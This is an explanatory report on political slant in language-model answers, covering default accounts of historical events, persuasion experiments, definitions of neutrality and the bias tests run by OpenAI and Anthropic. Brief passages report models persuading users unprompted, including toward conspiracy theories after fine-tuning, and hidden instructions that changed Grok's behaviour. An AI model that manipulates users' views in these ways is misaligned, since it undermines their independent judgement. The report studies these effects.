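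Both events are also about progressive movements, which matters because a model can exaggerate the politics of its subject without favouring one side. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) found this pattern by comparing biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's model. The Grokipedia biography read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. This gap does not in itself show favouritism towards one party, because the shift depended on each politician's own ideology. On both sites, the more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the author of the biography seemed, but this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Its biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left than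 Wikipedia's.

If GPT-4o exaggerated in the same way, its accounts of a strike and a student protest would be more liberal than Wikipedia's, but its account of a taxpayers' revolt might be more conservative. An experiment with two progressive movements would show the same liberal effect whether GPT-4o exaggerated in this way or had a general liberal bias.

Shu and colleagues' wider set of events partly addresses this. GPT-4o's default summaries of anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots also tended to have a liberal framing. The anti-union protests are the more useful example, because a model that reflected the politics of its subject should have produced more conservative summaries of them. The race riots are harder to interpret, because almost any accurate account of a mob attacking Black residents will make the mob look bad, so a liberal framing may be hard to distinguish from a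 plain description. The researchers also did not test whether accounts of these other events changed readers' opinions.

The "historian and teacher" role is less of a concern because the liberal framing persisted without it, although the participants read only texts written with the role. Shu and colleagues included it because recent research on AI persuasion had done the same. Most people who ask a chatbot about a strike give it no role, so a prompt without one would have been closer to ordinary use.

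Training remains the most likely source of the framing, but the experiment covers only one model from 2024. Shu and colleagues expect the bias to vary between models. Developers can change a model's politics considerably in post-training, so a current chatbot could lean more strongly than GPT-4o, less strongly, or in the opposite direction.

### Wikipedia as the comparison

Karell and colleagues chose Wikipedia because they wanted to compare the model with something people would otherwise read. They did not consider it neutral, and write that no source can be "unbiased". When they searched Google for the Seattle strike, an AI summary appeared at the top of the page and Wikipedia was the first ordinary result. For the student protests, Wikipedia came second. The difference between the two texts matters in practice for people who now read the AI summary instead of clicking on the article.

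This comparison can show that reading GPT-4o's account instead of Wikipedia's changes opinions, but not whether GPT-4o moved people away from what they already thought. Participants did not give their opinions on strikes before reading, and every group read a text. If people would have averaged 3.57 without reading anything, the default account had no effect and Wikipedia moved its readers to the right. If they would have averaged 3.40, both texts moved readers to the left. A group that read nothing about either event would have distinguished these possibilities. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) included a group like this. The study showed 2,004 participants mock pages of search results, some without an AI summary.

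The researchers also shortened each Wikipedia article to six or eight paragraphs, and may have cut details that made one side more sympathetic. They could have asked a strike supporter and a strike opponent to shorten the same article separately, which would have shown how much these choices matter.

Comparing a model with Wikipedia does not automatically make the model look liberal. In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) matched 17,790 articles on the two sites. Many of Grokipedia's articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a large minority differed, and those tended to be further to the right. However, xAI built Grokipedia as an answer to Wikipedia's supposed bias, so its articles are not default accounts in the sense used here.

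In the study, the political difference was mainly in the articles that diverged from Wikipedia, so an average over all 17,790 pairs would understate it for those articles. GPT-4o's accounts could likewise match Wikipedia on most historical events and differ considerably on a few, so an experiment with two events cannot show how common the difference is.

Readers who suspect that a Wikipedia article is slanted can see who changed it and why. In Yale University's press release, Karell contrasts this openness with the development of chatbots, which outsiders cannot follow. Openness doesn't guarantee fairness, and Creanga and colleagues note that although every language edition has a neutrality policy, editors apply it differently. Still, the edit history lets other people find and correct problems, while a chatbot user who gets a slanted answer can usually only ask again.

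### Would a label help?

The researchers told half the participants in each condition that their summaries were AI-generated or, for the Wikipedia version, written by people. They told the other half nothing about the source. Among readers of AI summaries, the label made no significant difference to recall.

Shu and colleagues' main article does not report whether the labels changed opinions. People who use a chatbot know they are reading AI-generated text, so the labelled half of the sample is closer to real life. An effect that appeared only in the unlabelled half would matter much less.

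Another experiment suggests that labels would have made little difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the labels changed who people thought wrote the message but did not significantly change its persuasiveness. This held across policies and political parties.

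Those messages openly argued for a policy, so readers knew that someone was trying to persuade them. A historical summary seems to offer only information, so readers have less reason to be on guard, with or without a label. The result matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar rules. Such labels show readers what kind of author produced the text, which may be worthwhile in itself, but not the direction of any slant.

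A warning about political bias might have more effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three-round conversations. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the consensus among academic economists, so the perceived bias made people less likely to accept a view that most experts hold. Similarly, a warning on a default account of the Seattle strike might make readers less likely to adopt the account's sympathy for the strikers, but it might also make them doubt that 65,000 people stopped work.

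## How default slant compares with deliberate persuasion

Reading a model's default account instead of Wikipedia moved people's opinions by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Comparing this shift with the effect of prompting a model to persuade would help show whether it is large. Researchers have studied persuasive prompting much more than default slant, and they often report shifts that look several times larger, though the numbers are harder to compare than they seem.

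### When researchers ask a model to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models and rated it again. The researchers told each model which side to argue for and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People who talked to GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or either of two versions of GPT-4o moved 8.6 to 11.8 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation.

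Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence. This moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. The emphasis on facts made some models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the facts strategy, compared with 78 percent under other strategies.

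Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message, which is closer to reading a historical summary than a conversation is. A message by GPT-4o moved them 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5 moved them 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people about three points further.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found smaller effects in two American experiments with about 1,850 people each. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on either immigration or whether teachers should bring their politics into the classroom. Some participants read a general message or one tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change. Most approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percent of the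 scale, compared with control groups whose messages or chats were not meant to affect their views. Neither tailored messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than the general message.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. It tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders, including champion debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the first two studies, models moved people 13.9 points on a 100-point scale and the debaters moved them 8.3 points, compared with people who chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

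The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

The importance of facts in persuasion makes it more plausible that an accurate historical summary could change opinions without arguing for anything. A summary of the Seattle strike also consists mostly of facts selected by the model. But a persuader chooses every fact to support one conclusion, while a default account usually includes some evidence against that conclusion.

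### Why these numbers do not line up

A five-point scale has a range of four points, so a shift of 0.1 equals 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Shu and colleagues describe their effects as similar in size to those of Argyle and colleagues, and on the 0-to-100 scale they are. The effects in the Hackenburg experiments are two to six times as large on that scale, but this does not mean that an instruction to persuade makes a model two to six times as influential.

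The studies used different comparison groups. Shu and colleagues compared the default account with a Wikipedia article on the same event, which may also have shifted its readers' views. The control groups in the persuasion experiments received no argument about the issue, so those experiments measured the full effect of the model's text. Compared with that kind of control group, a default account's effect could be larger or smaller than 2.5 points.

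The studies also differ in how closely the outcome question matches the text. In the persuasion experiments, people rated the policy the model had just argued about. Shu and colleagues asked about the appropriateness of strikes after a text about the 1919 Seattle strike, so readers had to connect the two themselves. An account could considerably change how someone sees the Seattle strikers but have little effect on their view of strikes today.

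Some participants also had more room to change their views. Argyle and colleagues gave almost everyone an argument against their own position, and in the 2026 experiments the debaters picked the issues they expected to argue most persuasively. By contrast, Shu and colleagues gave the same default text to liberals who already supported strikes. People who start out opposed can shift further. In the 2025 UK experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed.

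Even single persuasive messages had quite different effects in different experiments. GPT-4's general message moved Americans by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, while GPT-4o's moved people in the UK by 6.1. Both models were instructed to persuade, and people in both experiments read one short text. If differences in country, topic and question wording can produce a gap like that, the gap between 2.5 and 6.1 is very weak evidence about the effect of the instruction.

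### The same model with and without an instruction

Testing the same models on similar people, with and without an instruction, is more informative. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. Telling the model to argue for one side moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to ordinary conversations. The ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

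Two other experiments did find effects without instructing the models to take a side. The earlier one, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), took place while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. The researchers recruited 935 registered voters. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group of 240 wrote down their own views. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but their replies tended to favour Biden. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after. Those who talked to a model ended up giving Biden 1.5 to 2.3 points more than the control group, depending on the model.

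The study's best-known figure is the growth in Biden's lead among people who talked to a model, from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. It is larger than the average change in points because Potter and colleagues counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so someone who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new vote. The average change better measures how much people's preferences moved.

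Llama 3 favoured Biden most strongly. It moved undecided voters 7 points towards him but Trump supporters by less than one point. Some Trump supporters complained about the models' bias and came to support him more strongly. A mild slant may therefore influence opponents more than an obvious one, although the experiment did not test different strengths of slant in the same model. All three models are now long out of date.

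Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested spoken conversation. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to maintain one of the two positions or gave it no position, and never told it to persuade. Participants rated feminism again afterwards.

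| Position given to GPT-4o | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |

GPT-4o moved people by 3.7 percent of the scale even when it had no assigned position. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the model had a tendency of its own and was most persuasive when its assigned position matched that tendency.

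The second part of that conclusion depends on the starting point. The "not far enough" position had more than twice the effect of the "too far" one when both are compared with the control group. Compared with the conversations in which GPT-4o had no assigned position, the "not far enough" instruction added 0.59 (0.96 − 0.37) and the "too far" instruction added 0.75 (0.38 + 0.37), but these estimates are too imprecise to show which is larger. The two instructions may have been about equally effective, with the default conversation already leaning to one side. The Yale results looked similar, in that the conservative instruction had the larger effect when measured from the default account.

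The transcripts better support the idea that GPT-4o argued "too far" less well. When it defended "not far enough", it engaged with the reasons of 83 percent of the people who disagreed. When it defended "too far", it did so for only 25 percent, and it changed the subject in more than half of all conversations. Frantzi and colleagues note that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far", so the model may have had less to draw on.

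The 0.37 shift could also have a cause other than slant. Someone who has just discussed feminism with a polite voice may feel more pressure to give the socially acceptable answer than someone who has talked into a recorder. A comparison group that discussed an unrelated subject with GPT-4o would control for the experience of talking to the model, and a group that discussed feminism with a carefully balanced partner would also control for the topic.

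It is unclear why Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect without an instruction when the other two studies did. They may have tested issues on which the models leaned less consistently. They compared 43 models with American politicians and voters and found that the same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. A default effect may appear only where a model leans strongly and the reader's opinion is open to change. The Seattle strike could be such a case, since GPT-4o's accounts tended to be liberal and few readers knew much about the event.

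### Assistants that researchers gave an opinion

A model can also influence people while helping them write. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. Both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. Frantzi and colleagues cite more recent research in which biased writing assistants changed attitudes without users noticing.

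These studies are important because the assistant didn't argue with participants, but only suggested how a sentence might continue. That is about as unobtrusive as a slanted adjective in a historical account. But the researchers chose the opinion and gave it to the assistant, so the studies tested prompted framing rather than latent bias. They show that a hidden slant can influence a writer, but not that an ordinary assistant has one. The same limitation applies to an experiment that Potter and colleagues describe, in which other researchers built far-left and far-right chatbots and found that they moved people's political decisions on unfamiliar topics.

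A chatbot that is given an opinion does not necessarily influence its users. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) assigned 266 people either to debate a controversial topic with an opinionated chatbot or to read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position shifted more, towards the user's. Both the user and the chatbot shifted further when the chatbot had personal information about the user.

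### Models that persuade without being asked

A developer could also train a model to persuade for one purpose, such as selling products, and find that it tries to persuade people in other contexts too. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Persuasion* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Simulated users expressed doubt about 600 claims, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories, and the researchers recorded how often the model tried to change the users' minds without being told to.

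Before any extra training, the model tried to persuade users of 78 percent of the controversial claims and 91 percent of the harmless factual ones. One-sided arguments counted as attempts, so correcting a user about a simple fact would also count, which makes the second figure less alarming.

Chang and colleagues first adjusted the model's internal activity towards traits such as flattery or malice, but this did not reliably increase its attempts to persuade. They then fine-tuned it on about 1,000 persuasive arguments, after removing the deliberately deceptive ones. The arguments covered uncontroversial subjects, but the rate of attempts to persuade users of conspiracy theories rose from 23 to 59 percent. For matters of opinion, such as whether fresh juice tastes better than bottled, it rose from 59 to 72 percent. The rate for controversial claims hardly changed.

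The earlier finding that economics lessons can change a model's answers about crime and culture makes this result easier to believe. But Chang and colleagues tested only one small model, and they measured its attempts to persuade, not whether anyone was persuaded. They also did not ask it for historical accounts, so it is unclear whether a model with this training might add a lesson to a summary of the Seattle strike or might argue only when a user disagrees with it.

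### Telling the cases apart

Suppose someone posts a chatbot's account of the Seattle strike that strongly favours the strikers. The slant could come from the model's training, a viewpoint in the prompt or an instruction to persuade. If the prompt is available, it is the best place to start. A neutral prompt makes latent bias more likely, but training can also make a model persuasive without an instruction, as Chang and colleagues' model shows.

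The account is weaker evidence of whether the model was asked to persuade. Text with a stated conclusion, replies to objections and instructions on what to think about strikes today probably came from such a request. But because facts are so effective, a model instructed to persuade might produce an account that looks purely informative, but includes the kitchens and omits the electricity dispute.

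A persuader in conversation can also respond to the reader, for example by addressing a worry they have expressed about hospitals losing power. A chatbot giving a default account has no such information about the reader unless it remembers earlier conversations. Tailoring does not necessarily make a text more persuasive, however. It added about 0.4 points in the 2025 UK experiments, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit.

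The most reliable test is still to remove or reverse the viewpoint in the prompt and see whether the slant changes. The slant may change only partly. In the voice study, removing the "not far enough" position reduced the shift in opinion from 0.96 to 0.37, so nearly two-fifths of the effect remained. Someone who sees only the finished text cannot run this test, because they do not know which model or prompt produced it.

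### Do small effects add up?

In Yale University's press release, Daniel Karell says that the modest effects of default accounts "could compound if somebody frequently engages with chatbots for factual information". This is plausible, but Shu and colleagues measured opinions only right after reading. The effects would build up only if part of each shift in opinion lasted until the next account and the accounts moved opinions in roughly the same direction.

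The evidence on how long effects last comes from studies of deliberate persuasion. In the 2025 UK experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

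A rough calculation shows what this could mean for default accounts. Suppose each account moves a reader by 0.10 and 40 percent of any shift survives each month. Someone who reads one account a month would be at:

- 0.10 after the first account
- 0.10 + (0.4 × 0.10) = 0.14 after the second
- 0.10 + (0.4 × 0.14) = 0.156 after the third
- 0.10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.17 in the long run

Monthly reading would therefore never double the effect. Weekly reading would level off at about 0.5 points, a substantial change on a five-point scale. Daily reading would shift readers by more than three points, further than the average reader could move before reaching the end of the scale. So the effect of each new account must shrink at some point, and nobody has measured when.

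The calculation also assumes that shifts in opinion keep fading at the same rate. If they did, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet the 2026 follow-up found that about 14 percent of the shift remained. Some of the shift may fade quickly while the rest lasts. If 14 percent of each 0.10 shift were permanent, ten accounts would leave a lasting change of 0.14. But given the margin of error in the 2026 result, the surviving share could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 percent. Shifts from reading a summary also may not last as long as those from a 14-minute debate.

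A study that followed up readers of a single default account would need around 45,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a lasting shift of 0.014. A more practical study would have half the participants read many default accounts over several months while the other half read reference articles, then test both groups a month after the last reading.

The accounts may also push in different directions. Someone who asks about ten strikes may get ten accounts that favour the strikers, but someone who asks about a strike, a war and a tax law may get slants that partly cancel out. Chatbots may also adapt to their users. The one in Jiang and colleagues' debates moved towards its users' views, and ChatGPT's memory slightly shifts its answers towards the user's party. Long-term use might therefore strengthen people's existing opinions instead of moving everyone to the left.

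Regular users might also start to notice a slant and discount it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, telling participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party made its corrections 28 percent less persuasive. Most of the persuasive effect remained, so noticing a slant may not offer much protection.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. This is some direct evidence that repeated contact matters, but the experiments tested perceptual, emotional and social judgements, not political opinions formed from historical accounts. Argyle and colleagues say the effect of repeated exposure to political messages is still unclear.

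How often people encounter a slant may matter more than how strongly each encounter affects them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that the long conversations that made their models so persuasive are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness. A campaign has to find people willing to debate immigration with a chatbot for 14 minutes, whereas students and curious people ask about the Seattle strike on their own and receive the default account.

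## Attempts to make accounts neutral

Developers and the US government say they want neutral text from language models, but people use "neutral" in at least four ways. It can mean equal space for each side, agreement with expert consensus, approval by readers of all parties, or open disclosure of the writer's viewpoint. An account can be neutral in one sense and slanted in another.

### One war, four kinds of neutrality

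A user might ask a chatbot why the American Civil War began. Most historians hold that the Southern states seceded mainly to protect slavery. A rival account, popular since shortly after the war, is that they seceded to defend states' rights.

Giving each explanation for secession half of the answer produces false balance, because the evidence is lopsided. In its declaration of secession, Mississippi described its position as "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". A reader who saw two explanations of equal length would probably conclude that historians were evenly divided on the cause. Equal space would be reasonable for the question of whether the war could have been avoided, which historians still debate.

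Rules about balance can also discourage people from covering a subject. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed US broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall (2025) writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that many people believe the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid such issues.

An account of the Civil War's causes that followed expert consensus would lead with slavery and explain that the main right in dispute was the right to keep slaves. Such an account fits the evidence best, but consensus changes, and American historians of the 1930s and 1940s often gave slavery much less weight. On many questions, such as whether the Seattle strike achieved anything, there may be no consensus.

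Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard he calls maximum equal approval. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that is equal across sides. Stray sees this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

Stray's definition calls for equal approval from all sides and for the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, and these two rules can conflict. Suppose 60 percent of each side approves of one draft, while 75 percent of one side and 70 percent of the other approve of a second. Strict equality favours the first draft, but the highest shared approval goes to the second, since at least 70 percent of each side approves of it. The rule of highest shared approval seems better, because strict equality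 would reject a draft that pleases more people on both sides.

Readers can approve of an answer without agreeing with it. Someone who blames the war on states' rights could accept an account that names slavery as the main cause, provided it described the other argument accurately. But some readers may withhold approval until the account treats their explanation as equally credible, and achieving equal approval would then bring back the false balance. Stray accepts that the method won't always give an ideal result and recommends it as a default when nobody has more specific knowledge, but historians do have such knowledge about secession.

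Disclosure would leave the account as it is and add a sentence such as "This summary follows the view of most academic historians." This is honest and easy to do, but the model has to identify the slant of its text correctly, and the slant remains.

### Impossible, but a matter of degree

In *The Democratic Paradox* and other works, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued that every political consensus excludes some alternatives. On that view, choosing which disagreements to leave out of a supposedly neutral account is already taking sides. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about language models in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that no one can fully verify neutrality, because doing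 so would require knowing either what will follow from an answer or what the developer intended. Biased training and chance variation between answers are two technical obstacles they identify.

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but they don't make every account equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer. Asked whether the Seattle strike was justified, a model could:

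- refuse to answer;
- avoid the question by giving a related fact, such as the strike's dates;
- present all the reasonable views;
- give an answer and label its bias.

Each method of making an account neutral has a drawback. Refusing to answer is clear but leaves the user with nothing. Stating only a fact can still seem to favour a side, for example when a model is asked how much to spend on schools and gives the current share of the budget. Presenting every reasonable view can make an answer long and tiring, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Labelling an answer as biased does not remove the bias.

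The other four concern whole systems. A developer could give all users similar answers regardless of what the model knows about them, give each user a model that shares their views, or openly describe a model's general bias. The fourth relies on many models with different biases being available. The first two are incompatible, and OpenAI has shown interest in both. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make the default ChatGPT as neutral as possible, but that the solution was personalisation because "neutral" means different things to different people. Personalisation would give a union organiser and a shipyard owner different accounts of the Seattle strike.

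Stray argues that trying to make accounts neutral by training a model until they have no effect on opinion would backfire. Any change of mind would count as a failure, so the training would reward the model for hiding good evidence or even lying. A shift in opinion is therefore not proof of bias on its own. The slight shift toward liberal views among readers of GPT-4o's default accounts may have been an improvement if they learned relevant facts that were hard to find in Wikipedia's accounts, but not if GPT-4o left out the other side's best facts. The Yale experiment measured the shift but did not distinguish between these explanations.

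### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative question includes the claim that the country is "being invaded".

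GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. One-sided coverage, the fault closest to framing in a historical account, was among the three most common, along with presenting personal opinions and amplifying the user's viewpoint.

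OpenAI says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected the models most. OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero, so a low score can't be read as a percentage of biased answers.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code. Up to 1 percent of political responses could be biased if one response in a hundred concerned politics, or up to 10 percent if one in a thousand did.

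Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and mostly targets certain behaviours. A model describing a 1919 strike can avoid personal opinions, insults and refusals while still choosing facts that favour the strikers. OpenAI's score for one-sided coverage should detect this selection, but only if the grader, GPT-5 thinking, can identify the missing facts. The test does not show whether it could do so for a 1919 strike, because OpenAI took its topics from US party platforms and cultural issues. The test also excludes answers that use web search.

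### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing viewpoints. A model might have to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and then for the Republicans'. If it writes three detailed paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other, it fails. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

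| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably change the results, and Claude's includes instructions to be even-handed. GPT-5 may therefore have been at a disadvantage, although Gemini ranked first without a prompt.

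The pairs measure what this report calls prompted framing, because every request expresses a viewpoint or asks about one side's position. A model that argued equally well for both sides would get a perfect score even if its default account of the Seattle strike favoured the strikers. The test is still useful for a user who wants the other side's account. Its ranking also partly matches the ranking from the news summaries that Kennedy and colleagues collected. There, GPT-5 had the largest gap between left-slanted and right-slanted requests, and a later Gemini model had the smallest. Gemini was the judge in that study and Claude was the judge in this one, so the agreement is not just the result of one judge's bias.

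Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. These rates are much lower than the even-handedness scores because a model can be even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays.

The company also trains Claude towards character traits that include answering so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This trait suits a question about tax rates better than one about secession, where a plain statement of the evidence may sound liberal to some readers. Anthropic reduces this conflict in its other guidelines by asking for factual accuracy on every topic and for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

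### Can developers grade themselves?

Hall objects that both companies use their own models as graders, and says that models' ratings of political bias frequently differ from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic's checks partly answer this objection. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models frequently label neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left articles but only 2.0 percent of far-right ones.

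Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that when the graders disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4. A neutral tone can evidently lead a grader to pass an answer whose content should fail. This is a particular risk with historical accounts, since most of them have a neutral tone.

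### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, OpenAI told models to "assume an objective point of view". Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this as a user-level principle, which means a user can override it and ask for a one-sided account. OpenAI made a firmer promise about its own conduct in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, saying it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT.

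OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with no change to the firmest commitments, the "red-line principles", which include the promise about system messages.

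That promise would rule out a hidden instruction to praise strikers, like the instructions that changed Grok's behaviour. It does not cover latent bias.

### What outsiders found

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political issues and asked which way the answers leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. People rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly every model's answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school.

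In a later round, covering models released by late summer 2025, Grok was the most left-slanted and Gemini was again close to neutral. Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. That is encouraging for developers, but it doesn't show that people could detect a slant created by leaving out facts they had never heard of.

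In June 2026, the Washington Post tested newer models with the same researchers' questions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limited each answer to 30 words and sorted the answers by whether they included left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products.

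The word limit mattered a great deal. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes repeating the test while removing the restrictions in stages.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeat, no word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeat, no system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
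| The same, without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row differs because the questions changed, not because the models behaved differently. The post's author kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The percentages imply that GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers out of 150, and that 36 of the 51 were on questions the author dropped. All of Claude's left-only answers were on dropped questions.

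Dropping them was reasonable, because a model that argues only against conquest shows little party bias. Gemini argued both sides of that question, so it got credit under the Post's scoring for what many people would call false balance.

Counting the sides an answer mentions also misses any preference in answers that mention both. On the remaining questions, model judges found at least some preference for the left in 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 percent of Claude's, though most of the preferences were mild. The repeat therefore weakens the Post's headline figure much more than it weakens the general finding of a leftward lean.

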